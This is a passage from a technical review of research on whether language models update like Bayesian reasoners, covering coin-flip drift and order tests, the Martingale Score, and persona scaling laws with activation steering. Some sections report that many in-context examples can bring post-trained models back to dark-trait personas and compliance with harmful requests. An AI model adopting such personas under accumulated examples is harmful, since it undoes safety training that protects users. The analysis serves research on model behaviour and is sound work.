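The networks in these experiments were tiny. Bigelow and colleagues' 2023 coin-flip study looked for similar behaviour in OpenAI's commercial models. It treated each possible source of a sequence as a short program. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of n flips a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. A program that repeats "heads, tails, tails" gives that sequence a probability of 1, but it has a lower prior because it is more complicated.

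In one test, a GPT-3.5 model read a repeating pattern of three coin flips, and the researchers added up the probability it gave to the 3 correct continuations out of the 64 possible six-flip continuations. The model spread its probability widely at first, but put nearly all of it on those three as the prompt grew longer. In another test, GPT-3.5 judged whether a sequence came from a random process. For each of nine patterns, it gave a high probability to a random source until the sequence reached a certain length, then quickly switched to giving a high probability to a non-random one.

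Averaging can also produce the kind of sudden change that Bigelow and colleagues read as a sign of selection. Suppose a reader gives the repeating program a prior of one in a thousand. Every flip that fits the pattern doubles the program's odds against a fair coin, so its probability is 0.06 after six flips, 0.51 after ten and 0.94 after fourteen. A researcher therefore can't use the experiment to distinguish selection from averaging without knowing how sharp each curve should be.

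When asked for random coin flips, GPT-3.5 avoided long runs of heads or tails, as people do. A rule that looks at the last five flips and corrects any imbalance partly reproduced this behaviour. If four of the five were tails and the coin is meant to be fair, the rule gives tails a probability of only 0.2. Psychologists have used a similar rule to attribute the human bias to limited short-term memory. However, a transformer can read every flip in its prompt, so a five-flip memory isn't an obvious limit of the network. GPT-3.5 may instead be predicting the kind of sequence that people write when they try to be random, and a Bayesian predictor of human text with unlimited capacity would have the same bias.

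GPT-4 also generated sequences like these, but older models did not. Several open models with more than 50 billion parameters gave similar results when asked to generate flips, and Bigelow and colleagues replicated the judgement result in one open model.

### How the theory could fail

The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues has only three parameters, which is few for this much data. An earlier method, which fits the mixing weights separately for every combination of training time and number of tasks, would need more than 900 parameters in many of their experiments. Removing any one of the three parameters made the fit worse. However, the held-out combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so most of the test was interpolation between known results. The formula did less well on the long urn runs, which went beyond that range.

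The researchers also made choices that don't count as parameters. They picked the two predictors knowing that networks resembled them. They left out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor described the network well. In three classification experiments, networks memorised a few items, which the formula didn't predict because both predictors had about the same loss and compressed size. After this prediction failed, the researchers multiplied the size of the generaliser's code by five to fix it. They disclose the change and limit it to those three cases.

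Other results could count against the theory more directly. According to the formula, a network given enough training should always end up behaving like the memoriser, which has the lower loss. But some networks stopped partway when the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) stayed constant. Gradually lowering the rate brought some networks back to the predicted path, but this could fail when training ran longer, and in one case when the researchers changed the warm-up period from 500 steps to 5,000. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't explain this, and conclude only "cautiously" that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian.

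The theory would also fail if a network settled on a predictor that was both more complex and less accurate than an available rival. To check for this, a researcher needs a full list of the available predictors, and there may be more than two. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses four predictors for sequences in which each state depends on the one before. They differ in whether they memorise or generalise, and in whether they use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their formula to extend easily to such cases, but did not test it on them.

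### From urns to personas

So far, the formula has succeeded on sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave new tasks to future work. New tasks matter more for personas, because a user may ask for a character that no document contains. The formula is also least plausible as an account of Bayesian inference on new tasks, because it fixes the weight p during training and never updates it on the context.

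Suppose a network has been trained on two urns, one with 50% red balls and one with 20%. Its prediction is a weighted average of a memoriser, which considers only those two urns and has a weight of 0.9, and a generaliser, which allows any proportion of red. After ten red balls in a row, the memoriser assigns nearly all its probability to the 50% urn and predicts red with probability 0.5. The generaliser predicts red with probability 11/12, or 0.92. With fixed weights, the average is 0.54. But ten reds are about 186 times more probable under the generaliser, so a Bayesian who also updated the weights would lower the memoriser's to 0.05 and predict red with probability 0.90. Testing a transformer on unfamiliar urns could show whether it keeps the weights fixed or updates them.

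Applying the formula to ordinary text would require counting the tasks in the training data, but Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks. Dividing it into personas is no easier, because one persona with two moods can look the same as two personas, and choosing one description over the other would change both the number of tasks and the complexity of memorising them. In 2025, Bigelow and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a related model to a trained chatbot's responses to persona examples. A later section examines their experiment.

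The theory suggests that a model should memorise a writer whose work fills a large part of the training text, because the reduction in loss justifies the capacity needed to store that writer's habits. For the millions of people who each wrote a few forum posts, learning general rules about which traits go together would take less capacity than memorising each person. Andreas's artificial encyclopaedia had only three types of author, too few to test this. A version with thousands of types, each with its own mix of beliefs, could show whether a network that has learned the general pattern can also continue an article by an author whose mix of beliefs was not in its training data.

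## Whether models' predictions are coherent enough to be posteriors

Nobody knows what prior a language model applies to ordinary text, so researchers can rarely compare its predictions with the correct posterior. But some relations between predictions hold under every prior. If a model's predictions violate these relations on data whose order carries no information, its predictions for that kind of data aren't Bayesian under any prior.

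### Two tests that work for any prior

Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown rate of heads, θ. By the formula given earlier for exchangeable sequences, a Bayesian's probability for a sequence of flips depends on the number of heads but not on their order. The prediction for the next flip is a ratio of two such probabilities, so it can't depend on the order either. An order test therefore shuffles the flips in a model's prompt and checks whether its prediction changes.

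A drift test comes from letting the Bayesian extend the data. The Bayesian's prediction for the next flip is the posterior mean of θ. If the Bayesian samples a flip from that prediction and treats it as data, the posterior mean will go up or down, but it can't change on average, because the sampled flip brings in no outside information. With p for the current probability of heads, and p_H and p_T for the predictions after one more head or tail,

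p × p_H + (1 − p) × p_T = p

This is the martingale property, and it extends to any number of sampled flips. With a uniform prior, the prediction after one head is 2/3. Another head raises it to 3/4 and a tail lowers it to 1/2, so the expected prediction after the next flip is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

The two tests detect different faults, which three hypothetical programs can illustrate. Each starts with a count of one head and one tail. The counter adds each coin flip to its counts and uses the proportion of heads as its probability that the next flip is heads. The discounter does the same but halves both counts before adding each flip, so older flips count for less. The exaggerator keeps the same counts as the counter but squares them before calculating the proportion.

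| Program | Prediction after heads, tails | Prediction after tails, heads | Prediction after one head | Average prediction after one more sampled flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Discounter | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Exaggerator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.82 |

The discounter passes only the drift test, and the exaggerator passes only the order test. The counter, which is the Bayesian with a uniform prior, passes both.

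Both tests assume that the data are exchangeable. A Bayesian who suspects someone will swap the coin halfway can reasonably give recent flips more weight, or predict something different for the hundredth flip than for the next one. Failing a test therefore shows only that the model isn't acting as a Bayesian who believes the coin is fixed, so the experimenter has to make sure the model has evidence that it is fixed.

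### Where the drift test failed

Falck and colleagues ran the drift test on six models: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompts told the model that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution, then listed n of them. There were three kinds of data:

- coin flips, written as ones and zeros, with a rate of ones of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7;
- numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1;
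- patient records in words, in which 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of the others had a disease.

The model then extended the list with m samples of its own. For the coins and numbers, the researchers repeated this 200 times per set-up. Their main statistic was the average of the first half of each continuation minus the average of the second half, which should be close to zero if predictions don't drift. They used another statistic to check whether each sample was as strongly related to a distant later sample as to the next one. To allow for chance, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian reference model and checked whether the language model's results fell within the reference model's 95% interval.

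In the coin-flip experiments, most models passed when the continuations were short. With 50 observed flips and 25 sampled flips, the main exception was GPT-4, which failed at rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Failures were more frequent with 100 sampled flips. In a longer test without the GPT models, with 1,000 sampled flips after 100 observed flips, the samples drifted steadily towards 1s.

On the other data, models failed with shorter continuations. When the true mean was −1 and models sampled 50 numbers after observing 100, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5's samples varied too little. Their variance was 0.711, but a Bayesian who knows that the noise has variance 1 and is unsure of the mean must predict a variance above 1. When the true mean was 0, models often passed if the continuations were short. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

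The long runs are the weakest part of this evidence. A model with a 1% chance of abandoning the task at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues raise this problem, so they removed outlying continuations and concentrated on short ones. The failures on numbers and patient records are harder to explain this way, because they appeared within 50 samples.

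Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models became more certain as they saw more flips. Uncertainty shrank more slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than in the Bayesian reference, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally performed worst, and they were also the only models with instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 coin sequences brought it closer to satisfying the martingale property, though it still failed some checks.

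These results show that a capable language model can fail the drift test, but they are poor evidence about the models of 2026 because all six models tested are from 2023 or earlier. Later experiments use newer models, though mostly small ones.

### Biased starting points and fading evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a conclusion more favourable to the Bayesian view. They used open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from each model instead of sampling. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads when averaged over 50 wordings of the question. Telling a base model how often the coin landed on heads barely helped, and it generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially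 when the stated rate was 0% or 100%.

Showing the models actual flips brought their predictions closer to the coin's true rate than describing the coin did. Three flips in the prompt helped noticeably and more flips helped further, although some error remained even with 100. Larger models were no better at this. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model did worse than most of the smaller ones.

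To study the updates one at a time, Gupta and colleagues gave models a run of 100 flips in which the rate of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 and 0.25 for the rest. They fitted the predictions with the discounter's rule, replacing the one-half with a fraction γ:

heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the flip is heads

tails count ← γ × tails count + 1 if the flip is tails

If the flip goes the other way, the count is only multiplied by γ. A Bayesian who believes in a fixed coin has a γ of 1. All eight models had a lower γ, from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral. The weights of past flips add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), so a model's total evidence can never exceed the evidence from that number of new flips. The limit is about eight flips for Llama-3.1-8B, with a γ of 0.88, and about one and a half for the instruction-tuned Gemma.

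Gupta and colleagues attribute most departures from Bayes' rule to bad priors rather than faulty updates. This seems too generous, because no prior over a coin with a fixed bias gives older flips less weight. A prior that allows the bias to change would, and in this experiment the bias did change. Fitting γ on a long run of flips from a coin with a fixed bias would help distinguish such a prior from faulty updating. The models Kossen and colleagues tested also gave more weight to whichever labelling rule the latest examples followed, so the discounting of older evidence is probably not limited to coin flips.

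The discounter's rule satisfies the martingale property for every value of γ. A model that followed it exactly would pass Falck and colleagues' drift test while making quite different predictions from two orderings of the same flips. Its uncertainty would also stop shrinking once discounting removed as much evidence as each new flip added, which may be related to the slow shrinkage of uncertainty in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

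### What order dependence costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these failures refute exact equivalence. They argue that the important question is how much the failures reduce prediction accuracy, which they measure in code length, or log loss in bits. If outcomes follow the Bayesian probabilities, the expected extra code length is the KL divergence between the Bayesian prediction and the model's.

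The discounter shows how small this can be. After heads and then tails it predicts 0.375, where the Bayesian predicts 0.5, so the extra cost is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.375) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.625) = 0.047 bits

Swapping the two flips changes the discounter's prediction by 25 percentage points, but in either order, discounting adds less than a twentieth of a bit to its expected log loss on the next flip.

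Chlon and colleagues prove two main theorems. The first, familiar from the log-loss proof, is that the excess log loss over a whole sequence equals the sum of the expected divergences at each step. The second is that the average excess log loss from reading the data in a single order equals the excess log loss of the prediction averaged over orders, plus a remainder that is never negative. In the example, averaging 0.375 and 0.625 gives 0.5, so the averaged prediction has no excess log loss and the remainder is the whole 0.047 bits.

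Both theorems are identities that hold for any predictor, including one that ignores the data. They define the price of order dependence without showing that language models pay a low one, so the case depends on the measurements. After 256 flips, the extra cost on the next flip was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. For sequences with four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (These figures are for predictions blended with 1% of a uniform distribution, to rule out infinite penalties.)

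Those losses are small compared with the one bit of information in a fair coin flip, but larger relative to what remains to be learned about the coin. After 256 flips, a Bayesian who began with no idea how often the coin lands heads loses only about 0.003 bits per flip compared with someone who knows the rate. The models' extra loss is roughly four to seven times that.

Predicting well after 256 flips is also weak evidence of Bayesian inference in particular, because by then the Bayesian prediction is almost the same as the plain frequency of heads. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the two at shorter lengths, using Qwen2.5-7B's predictions averaged over orderings. After four flips, the model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the plain frequency, which often gives zero probability to an outcome that hasn't happened yet. The difference in divergence was 0.134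 bits. It was only 0.017 bits when the Bayesian prediction was compared with add-one smoothing, which is itself the Bayesian prediction for a uniform prior. The model avoids extreme predictions when evidence is scarce, as a Bayesian would, but the comparison cannot identify its prior.

The excess loss was larger on other tasks, so whether it counts as small depends on the task and the model. When Qwen2.5-7B continued a list of number pairs related by a noisy line, its excess loss was 0.388 bits after 25 pairs and 0.131 after 100. Chlon and colleagues also shuffled the passages of evidence supplied with factual questions. Averaging the predictions over different orders reduced the loss by about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

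This reply also doesn't fully answer the original objection, because Chlon and colleagues score predictions on data from outside the model, whereas the drift test uses the model's own samples as its data. A slight bias that has little effect at each step can accumulate over a long continuation. Models can therefore predict the next flip nearly as well as a Bayesian and still be unreliable for simulating the next thousand flips.

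### Beliefs that shift as the model talks to itself

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the drift test to multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They instructed a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one continuous output, and recorded the probability it gave to each option before every answer. The model's earlier answers contain no new information about the question, so these probabilities should not change on average.

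Llama-3.1-8B's average predictions moved markedly over about the first five answers to a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare the early movement to the burn-in period of a statistical simulation. They note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it, since individual predictions could still move in ways that cancel out.

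The belief that Llama-3.1-8B settled on after repeated answering was less accurate than its direct answers. It chose the right option for 78.0% of CommonsenseQA questions when asked directly, but its final belief was right for only 50.0%. Adding five seed answers to the prompt, drawn in advance from separate runs of the ordinary question, reduced the early drift and restored accuracy to 78.0%. The instructions for repeated answering included a sample output with a mixture of letters, which may have encouraged the model to vary its answers, although Kim and colleagues believe that it used the sample only for the format.

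They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B so that early predictions matched later ones. This greatly reduced the drift but did not consistently improve calibration, the match between stated probability and actual accuracy. If developers train models to pass the drift test, passing it will no longer be much evidence of Bayesian inference.

Reasoning in words offers another way for a model to shift its own beliefs. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether a model's starting opinion predicts the direction in which it will change its mind. Across many questions, they fitted the line

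change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian it should be zero on average, because a Bayesian who could predict the direction of an update should already have made it. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1, a model that starts with a belief of 0.8 will on average move 0.06 further upwards in one reasoning step than a model that starts at 0.2.

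The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, moral and political opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt had a positive score, which indicates entrenchment. The average score was 0.103 for the opinions, 0.086 for the papers and 0.037 for the forecasts. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely lowered the overall average. When two copies of a model debated forecasts instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none of the 18 was statistically significant, so entrenchment is not inevitable.

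In forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions. He et al. acknowledge that they did not show the same link for paper decisions.

One weakness is that belief was measured by another model, GPT-4o, which read each stage of the reasoning and rated how strongly it supported a claim. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators, on about 20 problems each. Random errors in the starting ratings can't explain the positive scores, because a rating that is too high by chance will tend to be followed by an apparent fall. A more serious possibility is that the opening sentences understate what the model being tested would conclude anyway. If that model is already 90% sure but begins cautiously, so that GPT-4o rates its belief at 0.7, the rest of the reasoning will look like entrenchment even though the model never updated.

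### Recovering a prior from samples

Researchers can also use this self-generated data to estimate a model's implied distribution over the hidden variable. In an exchangeable sequence, the long-run frequency of heads is the hidden rate. A researcher can let a model continue an empty prompt for a long time, record the final frequency of heads, and repeat. Each final frequency is approximately one draw from the model's implied prior. Starting from a prompt that contains flips gives draws from the implied posterior. Aswadi and colleagues, whose coin experiment appeared earlier, call this method predictive Monte Carlo.

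They applied it to small transformers trained on draws from urns, regression problems and sequences in which each state depends on the one before. When the training data contained only a few tasks, the recovered priors matched those used in training. The recovered posteriors also showed both patterns that earlier researchers had found in predictions. Models shift from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grows, and at intermediate numbers they generalise only temporarily.

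Predictive Monte Carlo can mislead if the model's predictions aren't coherent. The discounter eventually produces almost all heads or almost all tails when it is run on its own samples. From these runs, the method would infer a distribution over only two-headed and two-tailed coins. Yet the discounter still predicts 0.375 after one head and one tail, a sequence that neither coin could produce.

Aswadi and colleagues ran into this uncertainty when they gave a transformer a regression prompt unlike its training data. The posterior they recovered matched neither the memorising nor the generalising solution, and they don't know whether the network had departed from both or the conditions for the method had failed. Those conditions are hard to check, and tests on TabPFN, a model for tabular data, have been inconclusive because they need so many samples. It is also unknown whether the method carries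 over to ordinary language models. Aswadi and colleagues suggest training a small transformer on a known mixture of personas and using the method to track its posterior as it processes harmful examples.

### From coins to conversations

The order of statements in a conversation can be evidence about the speaker. If someone makes a false statement and then replaces it with a true one, a reader may conclude that the speaker checks their facts. If the true statement comes first, the reader may conclude that the speaker is easily talked out of the truth. A good Bayesian reader of dialogue should therefore fail the order test, and a model that fails it on shuffled coin flips doesn't necessarily handle evidence about speakers badly.

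Chlon and colleagues changed the position numbers that Qwen2.5-7B uses to locate each example in the prompt, so that every example seemed to occupy the same place. On a prediction task where order was irrelevant, this cut the variation between orderings by a factor of about 21 and slightly reduced accuracy. On a task where the first example mattered more than the others, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. The position information that makes the model's predictions inconsistent when order is irrelevant also improves them when order matters.

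The drift test needs a different form for conversations, because the next words should change as a conversation moves from greetings to business. The probability of a fixed fact about the writer, however, should stay the same on average. Suppose the writer is either the careful author A or the careless author B, with a starting probability of 0.9 for A. A true next statement, which has probability 0.895, raises P(A) to 0.955, and a false one, which has probability 0.105, lowers it to 0.43, so the average is still 0.9. The average stays constant for any Bayesian who samples from their own predictions, even if the text is not exchangeable.

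A researcher could therefore let a model continue a text many times and check whether its belief about the author drifts on average. The Martingale Score already works this way, since its claims, such as that an event will happen, stay fixed while the model reasons. It would be simple to substitute a claim about the writer's honesty. The difficulty would again be in measuring the belief, because a judge's rating and the model's own answer to a direct question may not agree. (A later section discusses the drift of character in long conversations.)

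The order test can still be useful for personas if the evidence consists of separate items, such as a writer's answers to unrelated survey questions. One format in *BayesBench* (2026) could be adapted for this. It presents coin flips, which are exchangeable, one at a time over the turns of a chat. An order test would have to leave out the total numbers of heads and tails given in the last message, because a model could use them to answer correctly without the earlier turns.

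Passing both tests would not show that a model's hidden variable is a person. The counter passes them perfectly by storing two numbers, and the program in the two-author example that looks up its predictions from two tallies would pass too.

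## Whether evidence for a persona accumulates as Bayes' rule says

Experiments with coins don't show how models handle evidence about people. A more direct test is to show a model N answers typical of one persona and measure how likely it is to answer the next question as that persona would. Bayes' rule predicts precisely how this probability should grow with N.

### What an ideal Bayesian would do

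Suppose a reader considers two hypotheses about a speaker, a boastful persona and the usual modest Assistant. The persona gives a boastful answer with probability P⁺ = 0.9 and the Assistant with probability P⁻ = 0.1. If the answers are independent given the speaker, each boastful answer adds log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2, to the log odds of the persona. With prior log odds of −6, which is a probability of about one in 400, the reader's log odds after N boastful answers are

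log odds = −6 + 2.2N

The persona's log-odds rise in a straight line with the number of boastful answers, and the sigmoid function turns that line into an S-curve of probability. The persona's probability is 0.17 after two answers, 0.64 after three and 0.94 after four. The chance that the next answer is boastful rises with it, from about 0.1 to about 0.9.

A smaller prior would delay the rise without making it more gradual. The reader's belief in the persona would still go from 10% to 90% in two answers. The steepness depends only on how differently the two characters answer. A researcher can estimate that difference from the ends of the curve, because the chance of a boastful answer starts near P⁻ and finishes near P⁺. So a model whose chance of a boastful answer climbs gradually over fifty answers, from near 0.1 to near 0.9, is not behaving like this reader.

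### A formula for the learning curve

Anil and others had found that when a prompt contains many examples, the log loss on the next answer falls roughly as a power of the number of examples. This describes the curve but doesn't derive it from a theory of what the model is doing. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from Bayes' rule instead. For a prompt with n identical examples of a behaviour, the probability of one more is

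p = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

Here ρ⁺ is the prior of the behaviour and ρ⁻ the prior of its alternatives. P⁺ and P⁻ mean the same as in the boastful persona example. When K is 1, the formula gives the exact posterior predictive. The log odds are log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + Kn log(P⁺/P⁻), so if K is 0.5, each example counts for half as much as it would under Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues call K the efficiency of in-context learning. They included it because an example can contain many tokens, and some examples are more informative than others.

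They tested the formula on transformers of up to 16 layers, trained on GINC (the artificial documents that Xie and colleagues designed), and on seven post-trained Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tasks for the Llama and Gemma models were two reasoning tests, a set of harmful requests, and questionnaires on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people). For comparison, the researchers fitted a power law, a "bounded" power law that also levels off when examples are few, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. The table gives each curve's typical error as a percentage of the average probability.

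| Curve | GINC, fitted to all examples | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Llama and Gemma, fitted to all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7 | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| Bounded power law | 2.7 | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| Logistic | 2.7 | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| Bayesian | 2.8 | 4.9 | 16.3 |

The Bayesian curve clearly succeeded only at forecasting from very few examples. Given the first 10% of the examples, it was still the most accurate for the networks with three and four layers, but the power law was better for the three deeper networks. On the Llama and Gemma models, the logistic curve fit significantly better than the Bayesian one. On the questionnaires, which are the closest test of personas, at least one rival curve had a smaller error than the Bayesian curve in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and trait. The differences were small. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Bayesian curve's errors on the three traits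 ranged from 1.5% to 2.4%, and the bounded power law's from 1.1% to 1.6%.

Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of real models is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but they don't claim to have proved that interpretation. They see the advantage of their formula in its interpretable parameters. On GINC, where they knew the true prior, the formula recovered five roughly equal priors, matching the true one. K also rose with the length of the examples, as expected, since longer examples carry more information.

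The values of K for personas are harder to reconcile with ideal updating. For the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, they ranged from 0.026 for narcissism to 0.067 for Machiavellianism. Taken at face value, this means the model needed between 15 and 39 examples to move as far as a Bayesian would after one. Uninformative examples can't easily explain so large a gap, because P⁺ and P⁻ already describe how informative the average answer is.

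A good fit by a rival curve is also not clear evidence against Bayes' rule. As with the coins of unknown bias, a reader who starts out considering every fixed rate of boastful answers equally likely will, after seeing n boastful answers, give the next one a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) of being boastful. The log loss is then 0.69 with no examples, 0.41 after one, 0.29 after two and 0.087 after ten. The bounded power law, with an exponent of 1 and suitable constants, can produce almost the same numbers: 0.67, 0.40, 0.29 and 0.087. So a curve that Arora and colleagues use as a non-Bayesian baseline can almost perfectly describe a Bayesian with a different set of hypotheses. Comparing how well smooth curves fit is unlikely to settle whether the model is Bayesian.

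### What post-training changed

The formula separates how readily a model adopts a behaviour from how well it then performs it. Arora and colleagues used this to ask whether post-training removes unwanted behaviours or only makes them less likely at the start.

On GINC, they fine-tuned networks on documents from one of the five concepts. After enough of these documents, the fitted prior jumped towards the favoured concept, though larger networks needed more training first. Longer fine-tuning also lowered P⁺ for the other four concepts, so it damaged the networks' knowledge. They then tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a network on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. This lowered P⁺ even for the favoured concept, and all four curves fit worse as training continued.

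Arora and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Post-training lowered the priors of the three dark traits and of compliance with harmful requests, but with enough examples the posterior still rose to its maximum. They take this as evidence that real post-training "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

Their own estimates suggest that this claim is too strong. On the personality questionnaires, P⁺ was 0.53–0.63 in the base model and 0.98–1.00 in the post-trained one, while K fell from 0.11–0.16 to 0.03–0.07. Post-training therefore seems to have made the model slower to adopt these personas but much more consistent once it had adopted them. The results do support the narrower claim that the post-trained model could still answer as these personas would. This fits Wolf and colleagues' theorem that a component that training has made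 rare can still return after enough context.

### Steering as a change of prior

In work on belief dynamics (November 2025, revised March 2026), Bigelow and colleagues combined examples with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's internal activations. To make the vector, they averaged the activations for answers that match a persona and subtracted the average for answers that don't. They then multiplied the vector by a steering strength, m, and added the result to the activations of one layer. A negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

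Their formula for the log odds of the persona is

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the prior log odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ is the weight of the evidence. The sigmoid of these log odds is the probability that the model gives the persona's answer. (The signs in the paper's equations are inconsistent, and here positive log odds always favour the persona.)

The steering term follows from assuming that a network's belief in a persona is linear in its activations. If the log odds of the persona are w · v + c for activations v, then adding md to v raises the log odds by m(w · d), whatever the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this constant shift as a change of prior.

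The exponent slows the growth of the evidence, as it does in the training formula of Wurgaft and colleagues. Here it comes from the power-law finding. If the loss on the n-th example falls in proportion to n^(−α), the total loss over N examples grows in proportion to N^(1−α). When α is zero, the total grows linearly, as it does for the ideal reader.

Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

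N* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the crossover comes at 6², or 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers it to 4², or 16. If α were zero, the crossovers would come at 6 and 4 examples. The table shows the probability of the persona in each case.

| Examples | α = 0.5, no steering | α = 0.5, steering adds 2 | α = 0, no steering | α = 0, steering adds 2 |
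|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The discount in this illustration is large. The first example adds 1 to the log odds, and the 36th adds only 0.08.

The discount also makes it possible to test the claim that steering changes the prior. Without a discount, a more favorable prior can't be distinguished from extra evidence, because both just add to the log odds. With α at 0.5, four examples alone in a prompt would add 2 to the log odds. Raising the prior log odds by 2 moves the crossover from 36 examples to 16, but adding four examples to the many already in the prompt would move it only to 32. Bigelow and colleagues fitted only the formula in which steering changes the prior, so they did not measure how much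 better it does than one in which steering acts as extra evidence.

They tested the formula on five personas: the same three dark traits, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona came with 1,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The persona's answer was yes to half of them and no to the rest, so a model could not succeed by repeating one word. They gave the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 answered questions, at 29 steering strengths, and recorded the probability it assigned to the persona's answer to a new question.

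The model's behaviour followed S-curves, and steering moved the curves left or right. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.98 over the five personas for probabilities, and was 0.97 for crossover points. The formula did about as well on Gemma-2-9B, where both correlations were 0.97. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.91 for crossover points.

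Within a limited range of strengths, the probability was also an S-curve in m, as the linear assumption implies. Beyond that range, the model's answers approached an equal split between yes and no, even with long prompts. In the models where steering worked, it worked best in one layer. It had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may represent the belief nonlinearly, that their method of making the vector may be at fault, or that the model may not represent the persona at all.

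### What the good fit leaves open

A correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers held out three neighbouring steering strengths at a time but never any number of examples. The formula therefore mostly had to fill gaps between strengths it had already been fitted to. They didn't test whether results from ten examples can predict results from a hundred, which would matter most in practice. The models' probabilities were also close to 1 for much of each experiment, and any curve that rises at about the right point will correlate well with such data. The crossover points are more informative, because a formula can fit the plateaus and still misplace the crossover.

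Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the formula to averages. They averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random prompts for each combination of steering strength and number of examples, because they wanted to model behaviour across many prompts. This makes the discount α hard to interpret, because averaging can make a model appear to discount evidence when it doesn't. Suppose a model starts with log odds of −6 on every prompt, and each example adds 1.5 on half the prompts and 0.375 on the other half. The log odds rise in a straight line on every prompt. But if we average the probabilities and convert the average back to log odds, the first four examples seem to add 4.9 and the next four only 1.2. Fitting the formula to single prompts would show whether the model discounts evidence or the prompts merely differ.

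If the discount is real, the model departs from the ideal reader. A defender can reply that answers in one prompt are not independent evidence. For the reader who considered every rate of boastful answers equally likely, the log odds of another boastful answer after n of them are log(n + 1), which also grows more and more slowly. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the theory's most precise prediction, that the log odds rise in a straight line, and so leaves the theory more open to the sceptics' complaint that the Bayesian account could fit anything.

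The formula for the S-curve is a logistic regression (a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) with two inputs, the steering strength and a power of the number of examples, and a researcher could use it without assuming Bayes' rule. A link between γ and the actual difference between the persona's answers and the Assistant's would make it Bayesian, but Bigelow and colleagues estimate γ from the same curves that it is supposed to explain. They also treat the probability of the persona's answer as the probability of the persona itself. If the two were really equal, the alternative character would never give the persona's answer, and a single example would rule that character out.

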